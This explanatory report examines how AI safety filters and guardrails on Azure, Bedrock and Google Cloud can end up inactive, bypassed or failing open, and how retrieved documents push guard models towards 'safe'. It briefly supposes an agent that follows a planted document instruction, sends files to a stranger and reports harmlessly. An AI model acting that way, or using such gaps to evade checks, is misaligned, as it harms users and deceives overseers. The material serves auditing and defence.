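A team that tries out a new check in annotate-only mode has to remember to switch it to blocking afterwards. On Azure OpenAI, any customer can run jailbreak detection in annotate-only mode. For each prompt, the service then returns whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the prompt. During the trial, "detected" should sometimes be true while "filtered" is always false.

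If nobody changes the mode when the trial ends, the service keeps returning the same two values. A chart of detections will look normal because the classifier is still detecting attacks, but they all still reach the model. The team can notice the mistake only by counting the prompts that the service filtered.

The same mistake can be hard to spot in a configuration file. Microsoft's June 2026 guide includes a sample file that gives each check one value for "enabled" and another for "blocking". All 14 entries are enabled, but the check for code copied from public repositories doesn't block. That is probably deliberate, since Microsoft encourages developers to display the source of matching code, and they couldn't if the filter had removed the answer. The same settings on the violence check would let violent answers through, and a reviewer who read only the "enabled" values would miss the problem.

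Annotate-only mode can still protect users, because the application's own code can use the ratings to decide what to block. For this reason, Google recommends BLOCK_NONE to developers who have their own moderation system. An auditor therefore has to check whether any code acts on the ratings before calling the filter inactive.

A filter can also have the right settings but not be attached to the model. In Azure's classic portal, an administrator can create a filter without attaching it to a deployment. If the school creates a filter that blocks low-severity sexual content but never attaches it, Microsoft's default filter stays in place. The default filter blocks medium- and high-severity content, but low-severity content can still reach pupils. In API7's gateway, by contrast, an unattached check inspects nothing.

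Attaching a filter may not be enough if the application reaches the model in another way, such as through an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, answered a customer whose custom filter worked in the portal's test panel but not when an agent called the same model. Varshney tentatively suggested that the classic agent service might not apply custom filters consistently. According to Microsoft's June 2026 overview, some checks still in preview also have no effect on agents, even when an administrator has assigned a guardrail that contains them. One is the groundedness check, which looks for claims that the source documents don't support.

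### The written policy as a setting

The wording of a guard model's policy is a setting. An operator can exclude a category by deleting its line from the policy or by never writing one.

Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* shows how to use Gemini as a guard model and offers sample policies, including one for checking what users send to an AI agent. That policy's examples of unsafe input include jailbreaks, off-topic conversation, requests for offensive material and attempts to make the agent criticize the company's brands. The policy doesn't mention self-harm, and it ends with the instruction "If you are unsure, say safe."

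If the school copied this policy for its homework helper and a pupil wrote about wanting to hurt themselves, no instruction in it would clearly cover the message. The guard model might still flag the message because of its general training, but the policy requires it to label doubtful cases "safe", which works like a high threshold. That may suit a shopping assistant, where a wrongful block could lose a sale, better than it suits a service for children.

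Google's other sample policy is for moderating posts and lists nine harm types. It does cover self-harm, but it has no category for publishing a private person's home address or for spam, which the guide suggests an operator may want to prohibit. These are samples for operators to adapt, and Google advises them to measure precision and recall on both harmless and harmful content. That test won't reveal a missing category if the operator collects harmful examples only for the categories already in the policy.

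### Why providers allow switches at all

Some users need a model to process the kind of content that filters block. A psychiatric hospital that summarizes patients' notes has to include suicide attempts. A law firm preparing a harassment case needs to search the abusive messages, and researchers who study hate speech need to label examples of it. A filter that blocks any of this material prevents useful work and may not protect anyone.

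Google advises developers who use Gemini as a content moderator to turn off its safety filters. Otherwise a filter could block an abusive post before Gemini had classified it, and the application would receive an error instead of a result.

Suppliers try to build some of these exceptions into the classifier. Microsoft's severity scale counts violent or sexual material in medical, scientific and journalistic contexts as "safe" if it is appropriate for most audiences. If the classifier always recognized the context, the hospital would have less need to change its settings. Google says content such as medical and historical discussions of violence can score low on probability of harm but high on severity. Its cloud API normally blocks on either score, so it could block a history lesson about a massacre even at the "block only high" setting.

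An operator with a good reason to relax a filter can often relax only part of it. The hospital might need to change only the self-harm category. Azure also has separate settings for prompts and answers. The operator of a moderation tool that receives abusive posts but returns only a category name could relax the prompt filter and leave the answer filter at its default.

Microsoft's approval rule requires customers to justify switching off the main filters, but it can shut out people with a legitimate need. In December 2025, a small clinic that wasn't already a managed customer could relax the Azure OpenAI filter no further than the high-severity setting. It could instead choose a serverless model, for which Microsoft provides a filter toggle, or go to another supplier. A supplier can enforce such a rule only on models it runs itself. Open-source image generators, for example, have shipped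 with safety checkers that users could remove from their own copies.

Google's default avoids this trouble for the clinic, but the school's developer has to know that the filters are off. As with thresholds, wrongful blocks are easier to notice than missing protection. The clinic will probably find a blocked patient summary the same day, while the school may not find out that its filter is off until a pupil has seen something harmful. This is a good reason for products used by children or the general public to have filters on by default and let operators relax them for a specific purpose.

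## Requests that pass without being checked

Even a filter that is switched on, attached and set to block can check only the content that the application sends it. Its result also has to arrive in time, and the application has to detect when it doesn't.

### Content the classifier never receives

Operators can often choose to check only one side of a conversation. The program agentgateway, which passes requests between applications and language models, lets them attach a guardrail to requests, responses or both. If the school checks only its homework helper's answers, a pupil's message about self-harm may trigger no alert, because the model's reply could be harmless.

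Filters do not check every kind of content. Microsoft exempts audio models, such as the speech-to-text model Whisper, from the Azure OpenAI filter. If a pupil speaks a question and the application passes the transcript to a chat model, the filter checks the transcript as an ordinary prompt. But the filter does not check a transcript that the application only shows to other people as live captions. The groundedness check works only on streamed answers, and only in four of Azure's regions.

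A filter may also miss harmful text because of the language it is written in. As of October 2024, Microsoft had trained and tested its four main text filters on eight languages, including Chinese, and warned that quality might vary in others. A developer, henry_coding101 (2025), reported in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* that a Cantonese term for cutting one's wrists went undetected, and tried adding it to a custom blocklist. When a filter misses such a term, the application receives the same "safe" rating as for a harmless sentence, with no indication of whether the supplier tested the filter on that language.

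### One message or the whole conversation

For chat requests, Microsoft's October 2024 guide lists the four main harm categories as checks on the latest user message only. The filter checks each message when it is sent, but without the earlier ones for context. It could therefore pass "What time does she usually get home?", which is harmless by itself but alarming after several messages about a grudge against a former girlfriend. The output check may help, but only if the model's answer is harmful enough to trigger it.

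Applications that check one message at a time usually do so to reduce costs. In a conversation with 20 user messages of equal length, checking only the newest message at each turn means processing 20 messages in total, compared with 210 if every turn checks all the user's messages so far. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has an option to check only the latest user message, recommended for speed and lower costs in long conversations. The option looks for the last user message that contains text or an image, because the last item in an agent's conversation may be a tool's result.

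Amazon's cloud company, AWS, gives a similar choice to developers who run models on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, developers can tag the user's input so that the guardrail evaluates only that and skips system instructions, search results and conversation history. The tags work in code but not in AWS's web console, so a tester who pastes a whole prompt into the console may see the guardrail block a passage that it would skip in the real application.

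AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* lists two modes, "selective" and "comprehensive", for guardrails that an organisation enforces on its applications. User messages and system prompts have separate settings, so an auditor needs to know the mode for each as well as which guardrail is in force.

### Text on the screen before the verdict

Chat applications usually stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. By default, Azure OpenAI holds back each piece until the filter has checked it, and stops the stream when the filter finds content it should block. The user can still read the earlier pieces, which the filter has already checked.

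With Azure's asynchronous filter, which Microsoft announced as a way to reduce delays, the service returns text without waiting for the check. If the model writes 50 words a second and the check takes two seconds, the user has about 100 unchecked words on the screen at any moment. If the filter then flags the text, the application has to remove words that the user may already have read or copied. A log that records the answer as "filtered" would be misleading, because the user saw some of it.

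Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for applications that can't remove content after showing it, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the asynchronous filter where speed is critical. If a developer turns on the asynchronous filter without writing the code to remove text, the filter detects harmful answers but doesn't keep them from users.

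### Documents and tool results

Many assistants look up documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the October 2024 guide, Microsoft's only check for these documents was the optional one for hidden instructions, which required the developer to mark where each document began and ended. The guide lists no check for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm in them.

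If the homework helper retrieves a web page with a racist passage, the filter therefore won't examine the passage as input. The output check examines the answer, so it can still catch the passage if the model repeats it. This check doesn't help as much with agents, because they can also take actions. An agent that follows a malicious instruction in a document might send someone's files to a stranger and then report, in harmless words, that it has finished.

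For agents, Microsoft's June 2026 overview also added checks on the data an agent is about to send to a tool and on the content the tool returns, both still in preview. In September 2025, Skytt asked how to attach a filter to an agent (*How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents?*, 2025). A Microsoft moderator answered that filters attach only to model deployments, and that an agent gets the filter of the deployment it uses. This answer is more definite than Varshney's suggestion that the classic agent service might not apply custom filters consistently. An operator can check whether a filter is applied by sending test content through the agent itself.

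A software update can also change what a guard checks. In June 2026, a request guard in agentgateway checked the system prompt and ordinary message text by default. By September, the default also included the results of tool calls, but operators still had to set a "scope" field to check the arguments that a model sends to a tool. Operators who upgraded without setting this field got wider coverage, and possibly some new wrongful blocks. Those who had narrowed the scope earlier wouldn't necessarily benefit from the new default.

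### How added documents change a verdict

Sending the classifier everything may not be the safest choice. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a guard model's verdict changes when harmless documents accompany the content it has to judge. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets and retrieved the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia for each question. Five guard models judged each question once alone and once with the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models with a moderation prompt.

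The question was equally harmful both times, so the verdict should have stayed the same. It changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, in 24% of cases, and 90% of its changes were from right to wrong. Out of every 100 harmful questions, it missed about 22 that it had caught before and caught only two or three that it had missed.

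The researchers also tested the guards as output checks, on 54,179 answers from eight language models. The guards classified each answer together with the user's question, first without the passages and then with them. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average. The answers had no labels showing the correct verdict, so the researchers read 150 of the changed cases and judged that 64% had changed for the worse. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most consistent guard on questions but the least consistent on answers.

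A single passage changed many verdicts, and adding more made only a modest difference. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though less often than relevant ones for most guards. With 1,569 harmless questions, many of which sounded harmful, about 14% of the input verdicts changed, but only a third of these changes were for the worse. In both experiments, the Wikipedia text seems to have pushed the guards towards "safe", which for an operator is similar to raising the threshold.

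Telling the guards to ignore the documents led to fewer changed verdicts in most cases. On input checks, however, it raised the share of changes that were for the worse in four of the five guards. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer reduced changes by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers.

The study by She and colleagues is good evidence that the surrounding text matters, because they changed nothing else. The percentages will differ in real applications, because those retrieve other documents and most of their users ask harmless questions. For an operator who wants to check both the question and the documents, the results favour sending the guard the question by itself and the documents in a separate call. The first call would then match the condition in which the guards missed fewer harmful questions. The study didn't test the second call.

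Long documents can also exceed a guard model's input limit. With eight or more passages, most of the questions were too long for Llama Guard 2, so the researchers left it out of those tests. An application still has to handle such requests. If its code cuts the text to fit, the guard returns a normal verdict on the part it received, and the application may treat that verdict as covering the whole text.

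### When no verdict comes back

A classifier can also receive the right content and fail to check it. If Azure OpenAI's filter is down or too slow, the service fails open, meaning the request still completes but without filtering, according to the April 2026 copy of Microsoft's overview. The response has HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error object in the "content_filter_results" field with the message "The contents are not filtered".

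| What happened | HTTP status | finish_reason | Filter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | none | none |
| The filter blocked the answer | 200 | content_filter | none |
| The answer passed the filter | 200 | stop or length | none |
| The filter didn't run on the answer | 200 | stop or length | content_filter_error |

Code that checks only the status and "finish_reason", which records why the model stopped writing, can't distinguish between the last two rows, so Microsoft advises developers to also check for the error object. When an application requests several answers at once, each answer comes with its own results, and the code has to check them all.

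The name of the field has also varied. In its October 2024 guide, Microsoft told developers to look in "content_filter_result", without the final "s". The response that henry_coding101 posted in January 2025 contained both fields. The one without the "s" held the error, and the other was empty. The custom blocklist had stopped the Cantonese term in a prompt, but the model's answer, which used it repeatedly, got through. Code written to the 2026 instructions would have missed the error and shown the answer. This is one developer's report, and no one who replied established the cause.

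Code that looks for a verdict is safer than code that looks for an error. With annotations, a checked answer has a severity rating for each of the four harm categories. The application can require all four ratings and treat an answer without them as unchecked, whatever the error field is called. The developer must first confirm that their version of the API returns ratings for harmless answers, because in one of Microsoft's scenarios, answers that pass have no moderation details.

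Guard models that an operator runs itself can fail in the same way. When She and colleagues set the smaller gpt-oss model to reason at length, it reached its output limit before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. If the application blocks content only when the guard writes "unsafe", an empty reply lets the content through. A developer who increases reasoning to get better verdicts could therefore leave about a fifth of the content unchecked.

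A configuration error can also block requests instead of letting them through unchecked. An organisation can use a central policy to apply one Amazon Bedrock guardrail to many accounts. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect or malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call across the target organisation fail. One typing mistake can therefore stop all the organisation's applications that depend on Bedrock, including those that handle nothing dangerous. AWS advises starting with a few accounts and checking the policy that actually applies to them.

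Staff will hear about the AWS mistake within minutes because nothing works, whereas an application on Azure can serve unfiltered answers for weeks without a complaint. The comparison isn't exact, because Microsoft describes a temporary fault and AWS describes a mistake that lasts until someone corrects it.

Software between the application and the classifier can let messages through when a check fails. MuleSoft sells a gateway that can send prompts and responses to a Bedrock guardrail. According to MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, the gateway returns an error after a failed call to Bedrock only if the operator has disabled its "fail-open" option. Guardrail calls also count towards an account's usage limits, and AWS tells customers to ensure those limits are high enough. If a busy account exceeded them, a gateway with fail-open on would pass the affected messages unchecked.

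### What each choice costs

Take again the messaging service with 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. Suppose the classifier misses its time limit on 0.2% of messages, and that these are a typical mix. (The figures are again invented.)

| | Messages without a verdict | Failing open delivers | Failing closed refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts in one day | 2,000 | 10 harmful messages | 1,990 harmless messages |
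| Outage of one hour | 41,700 | 208 harmful messages | 41,500 harmless messages |

At a threshold of 2.5, the filter would miss half of the harmful messages even when working. Failing open on timeouts therefore adds about five misses a day to the usual 2,500, while failing closed increases the usual 6,200 wrongful blocks by nearly a third. The one-hour outage lets through as many harmful messages as three weeks of timeouts.

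Failing closed refuses 199 harmless messages for each harmful one it stops, so it is worth doing only if missing a harmful message is more than 199 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. An operator who chose a threshold of 2.5 implied that this ratio, k, is about 9, so by the same standard this operator should fail open. However, a sender who can try again a minute later loses less than one whose message is blocked permanently. If a brief refusal is only a tenth as bad as a permanent block, the break-even value of k falls to about 20.

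The time limit matters as much as the choice between failing open and failing closed. If a developer shortens it to make the service feel faster, timeouts might rise from 0.2% to 2%. A service that fails open would then let 20,000 messages a day pass unchecked, about 100 of them harmful. The threshold and the filter's recall on the messages it checks would not have changed.

The calculation also assumes that harmful messages are no more common among the timeouts than elsewhere, which may well be wrong. Long messages take longer to classify and may be harmful more often. Suppose 10% of messages are long, 2% of the long ones are harmful, and long messages account for 80% of the timeouts. The 2,000 unchecked messages then include about 33 harmful ones instead of 10, and the break-even value of k falls from 199 to 59. Heavy traffic can have the same effect. A violent event can bring a wave of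 hateful comments, as in October 2023, which can slow the classifier just when more of the content is harmful. An operator can measure the difference by later classifying a sample of the timed-out messages without a time limit.

Security specialists usually treat failing open as a defect. MITRE's entry on the weakness covers any product that responds to an error by falling back to a state less secure than the available alternatives. Its example is a network switch that normally sends data only to the intended machine. When the switch's address table overflows, it sends data to every machine on the network, including any eavesdropper's. MITRE accepts that operators may want to choose what happens after a failure, but says the default should be safe.

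The web-security foundation OWASP (2025) added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which includes failing open, to its list of the ten most critical risks to web applications. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the category's 24 weaknesses. Several could cause an application to miss Azure's warning, such as failing to check a returned value or detecting an error without acting on it. Misconfiguration rose from fifth place in 2021 to second on the same OWASP list. OWASP found it in 3% of the applications tested and considered this unsurprising, because software's behaviour increasingly depends on configuration.

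These lists cover software in general and don't measure how often safety classifiers fail open. MITRE's advice also suits some controls better than others. A login page that fails open admits anyone to private accounts, so refusing everyone is nearly always right. When a content filter fails open, most of what passes is harmless, and the right choice depends on who uses the service and how bad the worst content could be. For the homework helper, k could easily be in the hundreds, and a pupil who waits ten minutes for essay help comes to little harm.

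### A missing score that looked like a real one

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows how the same fault can have opposite effects in two versions of one system. Cloudflare's bot classifier scores each request to a website so that the site can block automated visitors. The classifier relies on a file listing the traits it should consider, and Cloudflare's machines receive a new copy every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, according to Cloudflare (2025). The duplicates increased the number of traits listed from about 60 to past the software's limit of 200.

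Cloudflare's proxy is the software that handles this traffic. On its newer version, the classifier's code crashed and visitors got an error page. The older version showed no error but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots also blocked large numbers of real people, while sites that didn't use the score were unaffected.

The zero caused wrongful blocks because those rules treated a low score as a sign of a bot. On most harm classifiers, a low score means "harmless". If such a classifier returned zero whenever it failed, the application would pass everything, and its records would show harmless messages instead of a failure. Code therefore needs a separate value for "no verdict" that can't be compared with a threshold as if it were a score.

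The fault was hard to recognise because it came and went. At first, only part of the database had received the change, so every five minutes the system could produce a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack until they traced the errors to the file. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare promised, among other measures, to review how every module in its proxy behaves when something goes wrong.

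### Between open and closed

The simplest alternative to delivering or refusing a message that lacks a verdict is to retry the check. If timeouts happened at random, a second attempt would reduce the 2,000 unchecked messages a day to about four. If half of them timed out because of the message itself, such as its length, about 1,000 would remain. Retrying does little during an outage and can prolong one. When Cloudflare restored its service, a backlog of logins, together with repeated attempts, overwhelmed its customer dashboard for most of an hour.

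A smaller classifier on the operator's own machines can take over when the main one fails. Suppose it catches 40% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. During the one-hour outage, it would stop 83 of the 208 harmful messages and refuse about 415 harmless ones, instead of all 41,500. It needs its own threshold because its scores aren't comparable with the main classifier's. Cloudflare's email filter similarly kept working after losing one of its sources of information. It detected spam less accurately, but mail still arrived and Cloudflare saw no serious effect on customers.

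The backup also must not depend on whatever broke the main classifier. During the outage, Cloudflare moved two of its services to an earlier version of the proxy. This helped, but the earlier version had the same fault, with milder effects. A backup that uses the same configuration file or network connection as the main classifier could fail along with it.

Forums can hold unchecked posts until someone reviews them, since a post can usually wait. People can't review everything from a large outage. At 30 seconds each, the 41,700 messages would take about 350 hours. Holding them until the classifier recovers and then running them through it is more practical. A classifier with a quarter more capacity than normal traffic needs would clear the backlog in about four hours. This suits posts and comments better than live chat, where a reply after four hours is often useless. A service that can't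 wait could deliver the messages, check them afterwards and remove any it should have blocked, but some people will already have read those.

The service can also continue with fewer features. The homework helper could keep its prepared lessons open and turn off free-form chat. The messaging service could deliver messages between people who already write to each other and hold first messages from strangers. Cloudflare's login service was limited in a similar way during the outage, though not by design. New logins failed, but people who had already logged in could carry on.

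Each of these arrangements adds code that runs only when something else has broken, so an error in it can go unnoticed until the next outage. Testers can find such errors beforehand by making the classifier fail on purpose, which is called fault injection. The code also needs a rule for returning to the main classifier. Without one, a backup with 40% recall that was meant to run for an hour could stay in use for months.

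## Who can change the settings, and which setting wins

Several people can usually change how strict a classifier is, and they may want different things. A school district might require a filter for sexual content in all its applications, while the team behind one school's homework helper sets up only a filter for jailbreaks. Whether pupils get one filter or both depends on how the supplier's software combines the two settings, which Amazon and Google do differently.

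### The chain of authority

| Who | What they can usually change | Who can limit them |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Personal preferences, such as hiding more content | The developer |
| Developer | The settings sent with each request, and the code that acts on the verdict | The project administrator |
| Project administrator | The filters and permissions for one project or account | The organisation |
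| Organisation | Central rules for all its projects | The provider |
| Provider | The classifier, the defaults, and which settings customers can change | Regulators and, through contracts, large customers |

In a small company, one person may be the developer, the project administrator and the organisation, so only the provider can limit what that person does.

An application should never let a value sent by the user's device decide how strict the filter is, because users can change anything their phones and browsers send. Suppose the homework helper's web page sends the server the user's role, pupil or teacher, and the server relaxes the filter for teachers. Any pupil who changes that value gets the teachers' filter. The server should instead look up the role in its own account records and choose the settings from that.

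The same problem arises when a phone app calls the model directly and the thresholds are in the app's code, because each user has a copy of that code and can change it. *OpenGuardrails* accepts a threshold with every request. This is safe in this respect if the application's server chooses the threshold, but not if the server copies it from the user's browser.

Users can still influence the settings. A server can safely accept a request for stricter filtering, because a forged request would only block more content. Before it accepts a request for weaker filtering, it should check something the user can't alter, such as an age the operator has already verified.

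Similarly, if each request carries its own filter settings, an organisation depends on every developer to send the right ones.

### Making a guardrail compulsory on Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, a guardrail is a saved set of filters that a developer can name when calling a model. In March 2025, AWS let administrators require a specific guardrail (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). The administrator writes the guardrail's identifier into the access policy that permits an application to call models. Bedrock then rejects any request whose guardrail doesn't match the one in the policy, so a developer who forgets to include it finds out immediately.

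This works only if the application has no broader permission. Datadog, a monitoring software company, offers an audit check that fails any access policy allowing model calls without a guardrail condition. The check also fails policies that allow "all Bedrock actions" or "all actions", since both include model calls. An administrator who gives an application blanket access during an outage, intending to narrow it later, could therefore make the guardrail optional again without changing the guardrail's settings.

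Permission to edit a guardrail matters just as much, because someone who can edit the required guardrail could remove most of its filters, and every request would still specify the correct guardrail. AWS separates permission to create, update or delete guardrails from permission to apply them, and an application needs only permission to apply them.

### Enforcing a guardrail across an organisation

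With the access policy, developers still have to name the guardrail in every application. AWS later built a system that adds it automatically to every model call on Bedrock, and made this generally available in April 2026. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written during the preview, sets out the steps:

1. An administrator creates a guardrail in the organisation's central "management" account and saves it as a numbered version.
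2. The administrator gives the organisation's other accounts permission to apply it.
3. The administrator writes a policy naming the guardrail and its version, and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a department or individual accounts.
4. Someone in one of those accounts calls a model and checks that the response lists the enforced guardrail.

When an application calls a model, Bedrock can apply three guardrails at once: the organisation's, the account administrator's, and one that the developer names in the request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes the result as their union. If two guardrails contain the same control, the stricter setting wins, so a developer can add protection but can't remove any.

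A numbered version of a guardrail never changes. To relax the organisation's filter, an administrator has to save a new version and then edit the policy to refer to it. The policy can't refer to the editable draft, so nobody can weaken the filter everywhere just by changing the draft. AWS also refuses by default to delete a guardrail that an enforcement policy uses. However, a corrected version doesn't protect anyone until someone updates the policy.

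Developers can also tag part of a request so that a guardrail examines only that part, which saves processing. If an organisation honours these tags, each developer can exempt the rest of the request from the guardrail. During the preview, AWS advised administrators to prevent this by setting "input_tags" to "ignore", but the sample policy below that advice set it to "honor". An administrator who copied the policy would have had a compulsory guardrail that examined only what developers chose to tag.

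The current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* replaces that setting with "comprehensive" (the default) and "selective". Under "selective", if a developer adds no tags, the guardrail examines all of the conversation but none of the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. AWS's sample policy uses "selective" for system prompts. If an application under that policy put retrieved web pages in the system prompt without tags, the organisation's guardrail would not examine them before they reached the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends "selective" only for organisations that trust callers to tag the right content.

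The policy may also leave out some calls. An administrator needs a separate guardrail for each of Amazon's geographic regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, and a region missing from the policy gets no enforcement. The administrator can also exclude models, which is useful because Bedrock returns an error if a policy enforces a guardrail on a model that doesn't support one, such as a model that converts text into numbers for search. But a chat model on the exclusion list loses the organisation's guardrail, even if it is also on the list of included models. An auditor therefore has to check the policy's regions and exclusions as well as the guardrail.

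### When one policy replaces another

Bedrock combines guardrails by taking the strictest setting, but a policy that names guardrails and is attached to a department can by default overwrite the settings it inherits from a policy higher up. AWS's *Inheritance operators* describes this rule, and AWS's *Policy syntax and inheritance for declarative policy types* includes Bedrock policies among those that follow it.

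Suppose the school district's organisation-wide policy names a strict guardrail, and an administrator later attaches another policy to the secondary schools, assigning a lenient guardrail to the same entry. The secondary schools' applications would get the lenient guardrail instead of the strict one. Bedrock would still combine the lenient guardrail with any account and request guardrails.

The district can prevent this by adding an instruction to its policy that forbids lower policies from changing the value, and they can't reverse that instruction. AWS's visual editor doesn't offer this instruction, so the administrator has to write it by hand. Administrators who use only the visual editor may believe they have set a minimum when a lower policy can still replace it. AWS lets them view each account's "effective policy", which contains the final settings after all the policies are combined.

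### Google's floor settings

Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and answers with templates, which are saved sets of filters much like Bedrock's guardrails. Administrators can also set a floor, a minimum strictness for those templates. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that a floor can apply to the whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. Model Armor blocks developers from creating a template less strict than the floor or loosening an existing one below it.

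When floors at different levels conflict, however, the lower level takes precedence. A project administrator can keep the floor from above ("Inherit"), override it with the project's own ("Custom"), or remove it so that no minimum applies to the project's templates ("Disable"). The organisation's floor therefore limits developers who write templates, but not anyone who can edit the project's floor. Google has a separate administrator role for editing floors, so an organisation that wants to enforce its minimum has to control who has that role in each project.

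Model Armor checks a template against the floor only when someone creates or changes the template, so a lenient template that is older than the floor can stay in use. According to an earlier version of Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, customers with the higher tiers of Google's security monitoring product get an alert about such templates. Someone still has to correct the template. The floor also doesn't check whether a template meets the organisation's requirements for protecting sensitive data.

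A project's floor can also apply directly to Gemini model calls, without a template. The administrator then chooses either "inspect and block" or "inspect only" (annotate-only mode).

### One conflict under both rules

Take the school district again. The district requires the sexual-content filter, and the homework helper's team configures only the jailbreak filter.

| Arrangement | Sexual-content filter | Jailbreak filter |
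|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, with the district's guardrail and the team's | Runs | Runs |
| Model Armor, project inherits the district's floor | Compulsory in new templates | Optional |
| Model Armor, project sets a custom floor | Optional | Compulsory in new templates |
| Model Armor, project disables the floor | Optional | Optional |

On Bedrock, the district's filter checks a pupil's sexually explicit prompt whatever the team sets in its own guardrail. On Model Armor with a custom floor, the sexual-content filter runs only if the team included it in the template, which it isn't required to do. If the project applies its floor directly to Gemini calls, the floor determines which filters run, and it doesn't include the sexual-content filter.

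In Google's example, a folder requires a filter for malicious links, and a project's custom floor requires jailbreak detection. Google says that templates in the project must include jailbreak detection, but it doesn't say whether they must also include the link filter. They probably don't have to, since Google describes custom settings as overriding "any inherited floor settings". The district can test this by trying to create a template without the required filter in a test project.

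Google's rule suits an organisation whose departments have very different needs. A hospital's psychiatric department, for example, can relax the self-harm filter for its patient summaries without waiting for central staff. On Bedrock, a central administrator would have to attach a different policy to the department's account. That takes longer, but the people responsible for the whole hospital make the decision and have a record of it.

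Taking the strictest setting also combines the filters' mistakes. In the messaging service from the worked example, a filter with a threshold of 2.5 wrongly blocks about 6,200 messages a day. If a department adds a second filter with the same false-positive rate, the total will be between about 6,200 and 12,400, depending on how many messages both filters wrongly block. The department can't bring the total below about 6,200 by adjusting its own filter, because the organisation's filter will still block those messages.

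For protections that no department has a good reason to remove, such as those against the exploitation of children, the strictest setting should apply. Google's "floor" is closer to a default that a project can replace, so administrators who take the word literally could overestimate their protection.

### Approving a change

These rules determine whose setting wins, but they don't stop an authorised person from choosing a bad one. Independent approval, which *Persona Guardrail* requires, is meant to prevent that.

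An incident at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, shows why the system itself has to enforce such a rule. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing its review process for such changes. It promised to add further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up round-the-clock monitoring, and publish the prompts.

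The change affected a prompt, not a safety classifier, and the account of it comes from xAI itself. The case is still useful evidence about change approval, because a guard model's policy is also text that can alter a live product without new software. xAI had a review process, but people could skip it. An operator can make skipping harder by letting one person write a new setting and requiring a different person to activate it. On Bedrock, for example, one team could have permission to create guardrail versions and another to edit the policy that names them.

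### What the provider keeps for itself

Providers keep control of some settings and make customers ask to change others. For example, Google's filter for child sexual abuse material is permanent, while Microsoft has an approval rule for the main Azure OpenAI filters. In October 2024, Microsoft didn't let customers adjust the filters at all for the o1-preview and o1-mini models.

Some approval schemes apply to monitoring instead of filtering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documented controls of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, and customers need approval to have their content excluded from these logs. Google asks customers to agree to additional terms before they use some advanced models on its cloud, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and has separate abuse-monitoring arrangements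 for these models.

The same model can also have different safeguards depending on where the customer gets it. When a customer uses one of Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, Google checks images for suspected child sexual abuse material with its own classifier, in addition to Anthropic's filtering. A company that tests a model on one service and runs it on another therefore hasn't tested the exact set of protections it uses.

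Customers remain responsible for their applications even when the provider approves removing a filter. Microsoft requires customers to ensure that their applications comply with its code of conduct, whatever filter settings they use. It also monitors use of the service for signs of abuse, separately from the filters.

Turning off a check can also affect a customer's legal protection under the contract. In its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims. Microsoft says this coverage may require customers to keep the check for code copied from public repositories turned on, and to comply with the licence of any code it identifies. A developer who turns off that check to reduce delays could therefore give up this protection without the customer's legal department knowing.

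If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can restrict the customer's account. Anthropic, for example, can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. But the provider has to notice the violation first, and by then people may already have seen the harmful content.

### Whoever runs the code can remove the check

All these controls work only if someone other than the person they restrict runs the software. AWS can enforce a guardrail on every call to Bedrock, but not on a call to another company's model or to a model on the developer's own machine. An operator that runs a guard model on its own server can delete the line of code that calls it. An organisation can make these workarounds harder for its staff by reviewing code and restricting which outside services an application can contact, but it can always remove those restrictions itself.

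Ansari examines how far this limits regulation. The paper covers 20 mechanisms for controlling AI systems in use, in three groups: monitoring what a system does, verifying that the monitoring is truthful, and enforcing limits, which includes output filtering. Ansari first rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using academic papers and suppliers' documentation from May 2026. When the evidence left a rating in doubt, Ansari chose the more cautious one. The technology needed for 15 of the 20 mechanisms, including output filtering, was in commercial use.

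Ansari then asked how each mechanism would hold up against four kinds of adversary: the model's developer, the deployer who runs it in a product, the end user, and someone who retrains it. Each had low, medium or high resources, with a state as the example of high. Ansari rated every mechanism against each combination as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. These are the results for an uncooperative deployer:

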